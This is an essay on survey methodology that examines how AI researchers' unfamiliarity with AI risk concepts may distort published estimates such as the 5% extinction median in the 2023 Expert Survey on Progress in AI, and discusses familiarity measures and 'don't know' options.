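# How respondent unfamiliarity distorts surveys of AI researchers about risk

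## What the surveys ask and how people answer unfamiliar questions

Several research groups have asked machine learning researchers when machines will match human abilities and how likely they are to cause a catastrophe. The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among authors at leading AI venues. In the 2023 round, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point, and then divide 100% among five kinds of long-run outcome for humanity. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the median respondent put 5% on the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

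The survey's most quoted result is the 5% chance that researchers gave AI of wiping out humanity. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines of early January 2024 all focused on this figure. Yet only about one respondent in ten reported having given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so it is not obvious what the figure measures. Someone who has read and argued about the risk for years can report an opinion they already hold. An unfamiliar respondent is someone who, however expert in machine learning, had given a question little or no thought before seeing it in a questionnaire. That person has to form an answer on the spot, based in large part on the questionnaire itself.

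### How AI Impacts ran the 2023 round

AI Impacts tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at six venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 of the addresses did not work. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The 2022 round had gone only to a random half of the people who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 of them, or 17%, took part.

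Participants could claim $50, or send the same sum to charity, for a questionnaire that took a median of about 16 minutes. AI Impacts first tried the payment on a pilot group of about a thousand people, with a second group of the same size who got no such offer. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everybody. It also sent an advance notice and at least four reminders. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and left out any mention of risk, so that people could not easily decide to take part, or stay away, because of their opinions about it. (It did link to earlier rounds of the survey, so a curious recipient could have found out.)

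No respondent saw every question. Each person forecast four tasks out of a list of 39, typing three numbers for each. The survey then randomly assigned them questions about either HLMI or full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Everyone got the question about long-run outcomes and, near the end, one of three differently worded questions about extinction. The typical respondent answered all of this in a quarter of an hour, so they cannot have spent long on any one number. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's method, Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, explains that the team refined the questions by having test respondents say aloud, as they took the survey, what they thought each question meant and how they were arriving at an answer.

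Of those who began answering, 95% finished, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. AI Impacts cites these figures against the suspicion that unconcerned researchers dropped out when extinction came up. They are good evidence on that point, but they don't show that respondents had views, because a person without an opinion can still type a number. Grace and colleagues also note that the software probably did not let respondents continue past the question that produced the 5% without answering it.

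### The other surveys

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) put nearly the same question about long-run outcomes to NeurIPS and ICML authors in late 2019. The median probability respondents gave the extremely bad outcome was 2%. In the NLP Community Metasurvey of 2022, computational linguistics researchers were instead asked whether they agreed with a statement, and 36% agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked a small group how well they knew the central concepts of AI safety, and many did not know them. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these surveys and deliberately avoided asking for probabilities.

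| Survey | Fieldwork | Population | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Sept–Oct 2019, with a corrected version in March 2020 | 2018 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 524 (296 in the forecasts) | 20% |
| ESPAI 2022 | June–Aug 2022 | Random half of 2021 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | 17% |
| NLP Community Metasurvey | 2022 | Authors at computational linguistics conferences | 327 | 5% of a target population of 6,323 |
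| ESPAI 2023 | Oct 2023 | 2022 authors at six venues | 2,778 | 15% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | Authors of AI preprints, 2020 to early 2024 | 4,260 | 4%, or 7.6% counting every survey started |
| Field | Published 2025 | Mostly NeurIPS authors, with some PhD students and safety researchers | 111 | 10% |

The response rates need to be compared carefully because the teams counted responses differently. O'Donovan and colleagues wrote to 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 (about 8%) started the survey, 5,318 (about 5%) completed it, and 4,260 both completed it and ticked the consent box. The response rate for ESPAI 2023, the AI Impacts survey, was about 18% counting everyone who opened the questionnaire and about 14% counting only those who finished. AI Impacts had the higher rate on either count, which is unsurprising because O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment.

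AI Impacts ran a fourth ESPAI in 2024 and announced in October 2025 that the results were coming soon. As of June 2026 they were still unpublished, so 2023 was the latest round with published results. Other groups have been quicker. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. That is a policy preference, and we can't infer a probability from it.

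O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 replies by hand. Only 3.4% concerned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use and 8.8% for misinformation. In ESPAI 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The two findings are compatible, since a person can put a 5% chance on extinction and still worry more about misinformation. But the difference in format matters for unfamiliar respondents, because people answer an open-ended question with whatever is already on their minds, while a question about extinction introduces the idea and then requires a number for it.

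### From question to answer

*The Psychology of Survey Response* (Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski, 2000) gives the usual account of how people answer survey questions. It divides answering into four steps: understanding the question, recalling relevant information, forming a judgment from it, and reporting that judgment in the format offered. People can skip steps or go back, so the model is more useful as a list of points where errors can occur than as a fixed sequence.

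To understand the question about long-run outcomes, a respondent must decide how long the long run is and which outcomes besides extinction count as "extremely bad". AI Impacts concedes that it does not know which outcomes people had in mind. Definitions help respondents interpret a question, but only to a point. O'Donovan and colleagues did not define "artificial general intelligence" when they asked whether it was inevitable, and they warn that their result (51% agreed) depends on what each person took the term to mean.

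Familiar and unfamiliar respondents differ in what they can recall. A researcher who knows the subject can draw on arguments, objections and perhaps an estimate from last year, while one who doesn't may have only a newspaper article, a film, a colleague's joke and the preceding pages of the questionnaire. In ESPAI 2023, those pages varied between respondents. Half of them considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before extinction appeared even as an example.

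In the judgment step, the respondent turns this material into a probability. If there is little material, almost any figure between "negligible" and "worrying" will seem defensible, and small hints can determine the answer, such as how many outcomes share the 100% or a number that appeared earlier. Finally, the respondent reports the figure, usually after rounding it. Someone who thinks "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out" may write 1, 5 or 10, and the survey will record these as quite different opinions.

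### Non-attitudes and satisficing

The political scientist Philip Converse gave the best-known demonstration that people answer questions they have no opinion on. In "The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics" (1964), he used interviews with the same American voters in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. Individual answers correlated only weakly from one interview to the next, and about as weakly over four years as over two.

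Comparing answers given two and four years apart helps distinguish gradual changes of opinion from random answers. Suppose the two-year correlation is 0.4. If people gradually change their minds, each time starting from their last position, the four-year correlation should be about 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If a minority hold a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random at each interview, the correlation stays at 0.4 however far apart the interviews are. Converse's data looked like the second case. He called the random answers non-attitudes, meaning answers that respondents make up on the spot, having held no view on the matter.

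Others have disputed the idea that people answer as if flipping a coin. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions caused much of the instability in answers, since a person with a steady opinion will answer inconsistently when the wording is unclear. John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed in 1992 that most people have a mix of considerations that point in different directions, and answer from whichever is uppermost in their mind at the time. The second explanation seems more likely for AI researchers, who surely have some relevant thoughts about AI even if they have never assembled them into a forecast.

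*[Correction: the last sentence above should read "Zaller and Feldman's account seems the likelier one for AI researchers, who surely have some relevant thoughts about AI even if they have never assembled them into a forecast." The source markers in the table should also have a plain "|" with no backslash.]*

Zhang and colleagues came close to repeating Converse's test on AI researchers. In 2019 they recontacted all 352 respondents to ESPAI 2016, and they could match 49 people's forecasts across both surveys. But two sets of answers are too few to distinguish a change of mind from random answering.

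Converse's subject was what people have in their heads. Jon Krosnick, in a 1991 paper on how respondents cope with demanding questions, turned to how hard they work. He borrowed the word satisficing from the economist Herbert Simon for giving an answer that is merely acceptable, to save the effort of working out an accurate one. In the mild form, a respondent goes through all four steps carelessly and takes the first option that will do, or agrees with a statement because agreeing is easy. In the strong form, the respondent skips recall and judgment altogether and picks something that looks reasonable. Krosnick's theory amounts to a rough formula:

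likelihood of satisficing ≈ task difficulty ÷ (ability × motivation)

Non-attitudes and satisficing often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A tired expert can satisfice on a subject she knows well, and a conscientious novice with no existing opinion can spend five minutes working out a careful answer. The novice's answer may be useful, but it will still depend on the information at hand, much of which the questionnaire has supplied.

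### Why AI researchers are an unusual case

Krosnick counted several things as ability: general skill at complicated thinking, practice at thinking about the topic in question, and having an opinion ready. These tend to go together in the general public, but not among AI researchers. In the sample of O'Donovan and colleagues, 71% had a PhD, and people who train models for a living handle probabilities every day. Yet many of these researchers have had no practice at thinking about whether AI will end in disaster.

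Most experiments on survey wording used ordinary members of the public, and some of the effects they found were strongest among people with little schooling. Schooling may protect people from these effects by making them better at reasoning, in which case AI researchers should be fairly resistant too. But it may instead protect them because educated people have usually thought about the political topics in those surveys, which would help a machine learning researcher much less with a question about extinction. Grace and colleagues suggest that their respondents' expertise and quantitative training may make them less susceptible, which is plausible but hasn't been tested by running these experiments on researchers.

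Respondents' motivation is equally hard to judge. Researchers may care about their field's reputation and future, which would give them a reason to answer carefully, but the $50 was for taking part and did not depend on how carefully they answered.

### Framing effects and how to detect them

A framing effect is a difference in answers caused by wording or format that should not matter. Survey researchers detect framing effects with split-ballot experiments, in which random halves of a sample receive different versions of a question, so any difference beyond chance must come from the version. In a classic 1941 example, Donald Rugg reported that 62% of Americans thought the United States should not "allow" public speeches against democracy, while only 46% of a comparable group thought it should "forbid" them.

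AI Impacts built such experiments into ESPAI. Some showed large effects, notably on forecasts of when AI will reach human level, but others showed none. For instance, half of the 2023 respondents saw an extra example, about bias in AI systems, in the question on how much society should prioritize AI safety research. The example made no difference to the answers.

A larger sample does not reduce the effect of framing. Grace and colleagues point out that the average of many predictions can be fairly accurate even when the individual predictions are poor. This holds when the errors are independent and cancel, but a frame pushes people in the same direction. Suppose 40% of respondents hold a real belief and put the risk at 10% on average, while the questionnaire's wording leads the rest to answer 5% in one version and 15% in another. The overall averages are then 7% and 13%, however many people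 respond.

Agreement between versions of a question doesn't rule out distortion, because a split ballot can only detect the effect of what it varies. The four ESPAI questions on extinction-level outcomes produced medians of 5% or 10%, and AI Impacts reasonably concludes that the result holds across the different wordings. But all four asked respondents to enter a percentage. If that format pulls unfamiliar respondents toward figures like 5%, it would have affected the answers to all four questions.

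### Three faults that are easy to confuse

Critics of these surveys often treat three different complaints as one: that an answer does not express a belief, that a belief is wrong, and that a sample is unrepresentative.

Unrepresentative samples get the most attention. *Scientific American* raised the possibility of a bias toward alarm, which could arise if frightened researchers were keener to respond. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women 66% as common, but the team found no sign of a bias large enough to change the main results. AI Impacts adds that the median stays at 5% among those who had given the subject little or no thought. This is strong evidence against the claim that committed worriers produced the figure, but it also means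 that people who had barely considered the question gave the same median answer as everyone else, which needs explaining.

Wrong beliefs are a separate problem. A researcher may have thought for years about when machines will do all human work, report a firm view accurately, and still be wrong by decades. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents disagree so widely that few of them can be close to the truth. Better questions would not correct mistaken beliefs, but they would record them more accurately, which is still useful to anyone who wants to know what researchers think.

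Unfamiliarity directly increases the number of answers that express no belief, and a questionnaire designer can do more about this problem than about the other faults in a survey. Efforts to make the sample more representative can make it worse. Payment, reminders and a vague invitation bring in researchers who have no particular interest in AI risk, which raises the share of respondents who are seeing the question for the first time.

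## Finding out how familiar respondents are with the subject

To tell how far unfamiliarity has affected the answers, a survey designer needs to know which respondents are unfamiliar with the subject. Publication records don't help when almost everyone in the sample has published, and seniority is a poor proxy for familiarity. In ESPAI 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 48% of respondents with 20 or more years in their current field gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Respondents who reported having thought more about the subject, by contrast, tended to give somewhat higher figures.

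A survey designer can ask respondents how much they have thought about the subject, ask which of its terms they recognize, test what they know, or add invented terms to a list and see who claims to know them. These methods misclassify different people, so the choice of method affects who is counted as familiar.

### Asking people how much they have thought

AI Impacts asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The five possible answers ranged from "very little" to "a great deal", and each came with an example. "Very little" was for someone who could not remember thinking about it, "a moderate amount" for someone who read about it now and again, and "a great deal" for someone with a particular interest in it. Without such examples, a person who has had three conversations about superintelligence might tick "a lot" because their colleagues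 have had none.

In the 2023 survey, 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to social impacts, and 7.6% said the same about when HLMI would arrive. Grace and colleagues cite both numbers as evidence that few respondents were enthusiasts.

The next answer down, "a lot", is more useful for judging unfamiliarity. Its example was "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic", so anybody who chose a lower answer came close to admitting that they had no view. Grace and colleagues count 1,113 people who chose "a lot" or "a great deal" and 621 who chose "a little" or "very little". If about 2,700 people answered, as they did for the question on long-run outcomes, roughly 41% had their own views, 23% had barely considered the subject, and 36% were in between. On this evidence, most of those who gave AI Impacts a probability of extinction had no settled view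 about it.

Even that may overstate respondents' familiarity, because "social impacts" is a broad phrase. A researcher who has worried for years about AI and unemployment could truthfully answer "a lot" without ever having considered extinction, and would then count as familiar in any analysis of the extinction questions. Asking separately how much respondents have thought about the subject of each important forecast would solve this and take a few seconds.

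People also judge their familiarity with a subject partly by the questions they have just answered. In a 1984 paper, George Bishop, Robert Oldendick and Alfred Tuchfarber described asking Americans how closely they followed public affairs, either before or just after some hard questions about their representative in Congress. People who had just struggled with the hard questions reported less interest. In a survey about AI, difficult forecasting questions might make respondents feel ignorant, or make them feel that they had now thought about the subject quite a bit. Asking first how much they have thought about it avoids this, but someone who has just claimed to have views may then feel obliged to give a confident number. A cautious designer would randomize the order and check whether it makes a difference.

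### Asking which terms people recognize

Field instead asked respondents to rate how well they knew four AI safety terms on a five-point scale: "never heard of it", "heard of it", "know a little", "know a fair amount" and "know it well". The survey had 111 respondents, about a tenth of the people Field emailed.

The terms ranged from widely known to obscure. The alignment problem is the challenge of getting AI systems to reliably pursue human values and interests. Scalable oversight covers methods for controlling and evaluating AI systems as they become more capable than people. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main objective. Coherent extrapolated volition is the proposal that AI should aim at what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

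| Term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or a fair amount |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of the experts had "heard of" instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 16% knew it a little, so at least 37% had heard of it. The true share is probably higher, because Field's remaining 63% combines people who had never heard of the term with people who had heard of it but knew nothing else about it. Counting "know a little" as unfamiliar would raise the unfamiliar share from 63% to 79%, so it is safer to publish the whole distribution than a single percentage.

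Field also included four machine learning terms, which are a useful check on the method. Nobody was unfamiliar with "machine learning algorithms" and only 2% were unfamiliar with logistic regression, but 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimization. This is the textbook name for choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data. Many of those 43% presumably do this in their work without knowing it by that name.

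The same can happen with ideas about risk. A researcher may well have wondered whether a capable system would resist being switched off without ever having met the phrase "instrumental convergence". About half of Field's respondents agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI, more than the 37% who knew even a little about the term. Recognition of terms is a good measure of whether someone has read the AI safety literature, but it will class some thoughtful people as unfamiliar. It can also class people as familiar when they have given the problem no thought, because words like "alignment" now appear in newspapers.

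The sample makes these percentages uncertain. With 111 respondents, the margin of error on the 63% is about 9 percentage points either way, not counting any bias from who chose to reply. About 9% of the sample were AI safety researchers, and Field recruited most of them through an AI safety fellowship program. Among academics alone, 70% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence.

### Knowledge tests and invented terms

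Someone who claims to know a term may be mistaken, or may just be reluctant to look ignorant. A designer can get around this by testing people, for instance by showing a term with four definitions and asking for the right one. Some people will guess correctly, but it is easy to allow for that. If everyone who doesn't know picks at random among *m* options, and a share *c* of respondents answer correctly, then the share who really know is

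(*c* − 1/*m*) ÷ (1 − 1/*m*)

If 55% of respondents answer a four-option question correctly, the estimated share who know the answer is (0.55 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or 40%. The true share is probably lower, because clever people usually rule out implausible options before guessing.

In a survey of busy researchers, some respondents will look up the answers to a test, and others will resent the exam and leave. It is harder to decide what counts as knowledge. There is a correct answer to what "instrumental convergence" means, but not to whether advanced systems will display it. If a designer marks people down for rejecting an argument, the test will measure agreement, and its scores will correlate with concern about risk for that reason alone. A fairer test would ask what the argument claims and how its best-known critics have replied.

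Including invented terms is a lighter way to check self-reports. In a 2003 paper on the over-claiming technique, Delroy Paulhus and colleagues gave people lists of names and terms, one in five of which did not exist. A simple score is the share of real items a person claims to know minus the share of invented ones. Someone who claims to know eight of ten real terms and two of five invented ones gets 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Someone who claims to know only five of the real terms and none of the invented ones gets 0.5, and probably knows more.

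Highly trained respondents may be no less likely to claim familiarity with things they don't know. Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning reported in 2015 that people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about personal finance were more likely to claim familiarity with made-up terms such as "pre-rated stocks". The pattern persisted when the experimenters warned people that some of the terms were fake. The participants were not AI researchers, but a machine learning expert might similarly feel that any term containing "oversight" or "convergence" is roughly familiar.

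Good fake terms are also difficult to invent in this field. A respondent who sees "convergent oversight" could honestly confuse it with scalable oversight, and researchers coin phrases so quickly that a fake term could be in real use by the time the survey goes out. Survey designers should use several fake terms and search for each one shortly before fieldwork.

All of Field's terms were real, so there is no way to tell how much respondents overclaimed. If any did, the true share of unfamiliar respondents is higher than the table suggests. In a long survey, the best use of limited time is probably to ask how much respondents have thought about extinction specifically, then give them a short list of real terms with two or three invented ones mixed in. Together these would take about a minute.

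### The argument from equal medians

So far, people have used familiarity data mainly in a dispute over who answers these surveys. When Grace (2023) published a chart of every answer to the 2022 question on long-run outcomes, a reader asked whether researchers who were more concerned about alignment were also more likely to complete the survey. Someone from the survey's side replied that this was possible but that the effect was probably small, since the invitation was vague and respondents to the 2016 survey had differed little in their demographics from a random set of non-respondents. Another commenter wished for a couple of questions on a big conference's application form, which would reach people who ignore surveys, but doubted that anyone could arrange it.

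Katja Grace later made a stronger case in the AI Impacts FAQ, based on the 5% median among people who had given the subject little or no thought. People who have barely considered a topic are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because of it, so these respondents are hardly the worried enthusiasts whom critics suspect of producing the result.

A rough calculation supports Grace without using any subgroup's median. Suppose the 10.3% who had thought "a great deal" gave the highest answers in the sample. If we remove them, the new median is the answer at about the 45th percentile of the full sample. According to AI Impacts, that answer is 5% on the extinction questions, the same as the original median. Even on this least favorable assumption, a small, committed group cannot have moved the median much.

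However, the argument covers only committed worriers. People who have thought little about AI but are mildly uneasy about it may be a bit more willing to take part than colleagues who find the topic boring.

More importantly, the medians could also be equal because 5% is a default answer. To someone who has never considered extinction, 0% may look reckless, 1% oddly precise and 20% alarmist, so they answer 5%. If most unfamiliar respondents reason this way, their median will be 5% whatever the familiar respondents believe, and the two groups will match if the familiar respondents' median happens to be near 5% too. The groups would also match if all the researchers had absorbed the same sensible estimate from the culture of their field, and we can't tell from the medians which of these happened.

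Medians can also hide differences between groups that answer in round numbers. A group's median is 5% whenever fewer than half of its members answer below 5% and fewer than half answer above it. Two groups could both have a median of 5% even if 10% of people in one and 45% in the other gave an answer of 10% or higher.

A better test would measure how much answers change when the wording changes. If respondents who had thought little about the subject are giving default answers rather than reporting beliefs, the wording should affect their answers more. AI Impacts has the data for this test, because it randomized the wording of several questions and also asked how much respondents had thought about the subject. But the groups would be small. About 660 people saw each of the two less common extinction questions, and if 23% of them had thought little about the subject, each group would have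 about 150 people. The share answering 10% or more would then have to differ by about 11 percentage points between the two wordings to be distinguishable from chance.

### A conflict between two published tables

Besides the extinction questions, Grace and colleagues break down answers to the question about long-run outcomes by prior thought. The two tables showing this breakdown, in the appendix to the 2025 journal version, contradict each other.

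One table gives the share of each group that put more than 10% on an outcome. For those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal", it lists 71% for extremely bad outcomes and 41% for extremely good ones. The other table gives medians, and for people who had thought more, it lists 5% for extremely bad outcomes and 15% for extremely good ones. For both outcomes, the share and the median are incompatible. If 71% of a group answered above 10%, the median must also be above 10%, so it can't be 5%. If the median is 15%, at least half the group answered above 10%, so the share can't be 41%.

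Both contradictions disappear if somebody typed the 41% and the 71% in each other's places.

| Share giving more than 10% to | Little thought (621 people) | More thought (1,113 people), as printed | More thought, with the two figures exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good outcomes | 68% | 41% | 71% |
| Extremely bad outcomes | 34% | 71% | 41% |

The results for the whole sample also suggest that the printed 71% should be 41%. In the January 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues report that 37.8% of all respondents, or about 1,022 of 2,704, gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. Among the 621 who had thought little about the subject, 34% did so, or about 211 people. If 71% of those who had thought more did so, they would add another 790, leaving only 21 of the roughly 970 people in between. That is about 2%, which is implausibly low for a group between 34% and 71%. At 41%,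 those who had thought more would add 456, leaving 355, or about 37% of the middle group. The shares would then rise steadily with thought, from 34% to 37% to 41%.

(This treats "more than 10%" as including 10% itself. The authors seem to have meant that, because 68% of the group with little thought could not have put more than 10% on extremely good outcomes when its median was exactly 10%. If the phrase did exclude answers of 10%, the printed 71% would be even harder to fit in.)

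The 5% median therefore stands, and the figure for extremely bad outcomes is almost certainly 41%. AI Impacts also describes people who had thought more as giving "similar and somewhat higher" numbers, which fits 41% much better than 71%. The preprint has the same conflict between the same two tables, so the error predates the journal version. Grace and colleagues have put the anonymized data on the Open Science Framework, a public repository. Tom Adamczewski has released open-source code for analyzing it (*Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*), so counting the responses directly would be easy.

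As printed, the figures suggest that people who think about advanced AI become far more pessimistic, and Grace and colleagues describe them as "substantially" less likely to give weight to extremely good outcomes. With the figures exchanged to correct the error, these people are 7 percentage points more likely than the others to take extremely bad outcomes seriously. That gap is modest but probably real, since it is about three times its standard error. They are also 3 points more likely to take extremely good outcomes seriously, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

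### Why familiar respondents report more concern

On the extinction questions, Grace and colleagues found a median of 9% among people who had thought more and 5% among those who had thought little. The difference is in the same direction as on the question about long-run outcomes, and it may be just as modest, even though one median is nearly double the other. Hardly anybody answers exactly 9%, so a median of 9% means that just under half of the group answered 10% or more. If that share was, say, 49% in one group and 43% in the other, the medians could easily be 9% and 5%.

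Field found a similar pattern with technical terms. The better respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence", the less they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers, and with a sample this size the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.05 to −0.4. Of those who knew "scalable oversight" at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI systems off, compared with 41% of the other respondents. The familiar group had about 25 people at most, so its 15% is three or four respondents. Some of the others in that group were surely safety researchers, who know the terms from a job they chose because they were worried. An obvious check would be to repeat the analysis without them.

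Field suggests that skepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. If so, unfamiliar respondents would give higher risk estimates if they knew more. But the evidence would look the same if people who already found the idea of extinction alarming were more likely to read about it than people who found it silly. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this for their own data. Someone may also have spent an afternoon looking into the subject and decided that it was nonsense. That person will truthfully report having given it little thought, even though their low probability is a considered judgment. Field's attempt to change opinions with short, randomly assigned readings produced no clear shift, but reading a few pages is a poor test of the effect of long familiarity.

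Selection into the survey may exaggerate the pattern. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who did not want to take part a link to explain why. Only 12 replied, and two mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down or a loss of attention to other problems. Twelve replies are too few to show how common this is. But researchers who refuse for these reasons have clearly thought about the subject and are probably not very worried about extinction, so their absence would raise the median among familiar respondents but not among unfamiliar ones.

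Discarding the unfamiliar respondents would not correct the estimate, because the 9% median comes from people who chose to think about AI risk and then chose to answer. We can't assume that other researchers would reach the same figure if they thought about the question as much.

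## Deciding whether to offer a "don't know" option

A survey designer has to decide what respondents can do when they have no view on a question. The simplest choice is to require an answer. The designer can also let people skip the question, list "don't know" among the answers, or first ask a filter question about whether they have a view. A more elaborate version of the "don't know" option lists separate reasons for not answering, such as "I'm not informed enough" and "the question is badly posed".

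| Choice | What an unfamiliar respondent will probably do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Required answer | Make something up, or abandon the survey | Made-up answers look just like considered ones |
| Permission to skip | Make something up, because few people skip | A blank doesn't show why someone skipped |
| Don't-know option | Choose it, or pick the middle of the scale | Some people with a view choose it to save effort |
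| Filter question | Admit to having no view, and never see the main question | It also removes people with tentative views |
| Separate reasons | Choose "not informed" | There is more to read on every question |

Survey researchers have long disagreed about whether to offer a "don't know" option. Supporters argue that without it, people with no opinion will invent one. Critics reply that people who have an opinion will use the option to avoid working out what it is. Both happen, so the choice depends on which is more common among the survey's respondents.

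### Opinions about laws that did not exist

Questions about things nobody could know provide the plainest evidence that people invent answers. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and three colleagues asked people whether the 1975 Public Affairs Act, which did not exist, should be repealed. About a third of respondents gave an opinion. When interviewers began by asking whether people had an opinion on the matter, the share fell to about one in ten.

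Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser published a similar experiment in the same year, using real legislation on agricultural trade and monetary control that very few people would have heard of. They got almost the same result, with about a third of respondents taking a side when there was no filter question and about one in ten when there was one.

About two thirds of the people in these interviews said "I don't know" even though nobody had suggested it. An online questionnaire has no interviewer to say that to, so the share who invent an answer could well be higher.

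Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, asked the British public about fictitious bills, with no filter question. Roughly 10 to 15% of people supported or opposed the bills. That is well below the third in the American experiment, perhaps partly because the British scale had a middle answer, "neither support nor oppose", that people without an opinion could choose.

Respondents' asides to the interviewers in Schuman and Presser's study showed that they were guessing what the obscure bills were about. They then gave a sincere opinion on whatever they had guessed. Their opinions also correlated with their confidence in the government, so they did not seem to be choosing at random. An AI researcher who has never considered extinction may similarly replace the question with an easier one about whether the field is heading in a good direction. Such answers don't cancel out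 across a large sample. They also correlate sensibly with a person's other answers, so these correlations are not evidence that respondents had a view beforehand.

The American researchers had found invented opinions mostly among less educated people. Sturgis and Smith found them more often among people who said they were interested in politics, and less often among those who did well on a test of political knowledge. Knowledge had the weaker effect. The link with interest was stronger when interviewers asked about interest first, presumably because people who had just claimed to follow politics felt they ought to have an opinion. AI researchers could feel the same pressure when a survey first asks how much they have thought about AI risk.

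AI researchers are interested in AI, and other people expect them to have opinions about its future, but many of them lack the specific knowledge that would make them cautious about answering.

### How many people take the option

People also give opinions on real issues that they know little about. Tom Smith's *Nonattitudes* (1981) describes a 1956 study of adults in Champaign-Urbana, Illinois. Between 62% and 83% of those who didn't know a basic fact about an issue still had an opinion on it. Some of these opinions were meaningful, since a person can reasonably favor a balanced budget without knowing the size of the deficit. Smith argues that people's views range from firm to nonexistent, with no sharp line between attitudes and non-attitudes.

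When interviewers offer "don't know" as an option, many more people choose it. According to Smith, the increase is typically 20 to 25 percentage points. In the 1978 General Social Survey, a large American survey, 4.7% of people failed to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative when interviewers didn't mention the option, compared with 22.4% when they did.

These figures don't settle the argument, because the extra 18% may have had no political position, or may have had one and found it easier not to work it out.

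### The case against the option

In a 2002 paper, Jon Krosnick and colleagues tried to find out which it was. They analyzed nine experiments that offered a no-opinion option to some respondents but not others. The experiments came from three household surveys conducted in person and by telephone around 1990.

The "don't know" option appealed most to people with the least schooling and to people who put little effort into answering. It was also more popular late in the questionnaire and among people who answered in secret instead of telling the interviewer. This pattern is consistent with satisficing, which means settling for an acceptable answer to save effort. A lack of opinions alone wouldn't explain why the option became more popular as the interview went on.

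Krosnick and colleagues then tested whether omitting the "don't know" option made the answers worse. If people without opinions had been making up random answers, those answers should have changed more when researchers asked again later, and shifted less when researchers deliberately changed the question in a way that ought to matter. They found neither effect, and concluded that omitting the option did not harm data quality and that including it could lose some meaningful opinions.

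Many survey organizations now follow this advice. But both tests are designed to detect random answers, and the experiments on obscure bills suggest that people without a view often construct an answer from something they do believe. A researcher who has never thought about extinction but is generally cheerful about technology would pass both tests if she answered 1% in both October and April and gave a higher figure when the question described a more dangerous system.

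When a researcher unfamiliar with AI risk answers the question, her answer is a fair measure of her general outlook, so someone studying the mood of the field may want to include it. But newspapers tend to present the survey's figure as what experts have concluded about the risk, and her answer is a poor measure of that.

### The 2024 reassessment

In *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) asked whether Krosnick's advice still holds now that most surveys are online. In late 2022 they put eight policy questions to 4,810 American adults recruited online through Prolific. Each question had two answers, such as support and oppose, and a random half of the respondents also saw "don't know" underneath. The researchers told everyone beforehand that they could skip any question.

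Respondents who had no don't-know option left only 10 of 19,240 responses blank, or 0.05%. Among those who had the option, 15% of responses were "don't know" or blank. The share choosing "don't know" ranged from about 6% on the minimum wage to 20% on capital gains tax and 38.5% on the federal estate tax.

Later in the survey, the researchers repeated three of the questions, adding or removing the "don't know" option. One respondent had chosen "don't know" on the estate tax question and complained when the option was gone the second time, writing "I had no idea at all what to answer on that one". The respondent picked an answer anyway, which would have looked like an ordinary opinion in the data.

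Leaving out the "don't know" option made little difference to the overall balance of opinion. Without it, support was on average about 1 percentage point closer to an even split, which could easily be due to chance. The largest shift was 3 points, on vaccine mandates.

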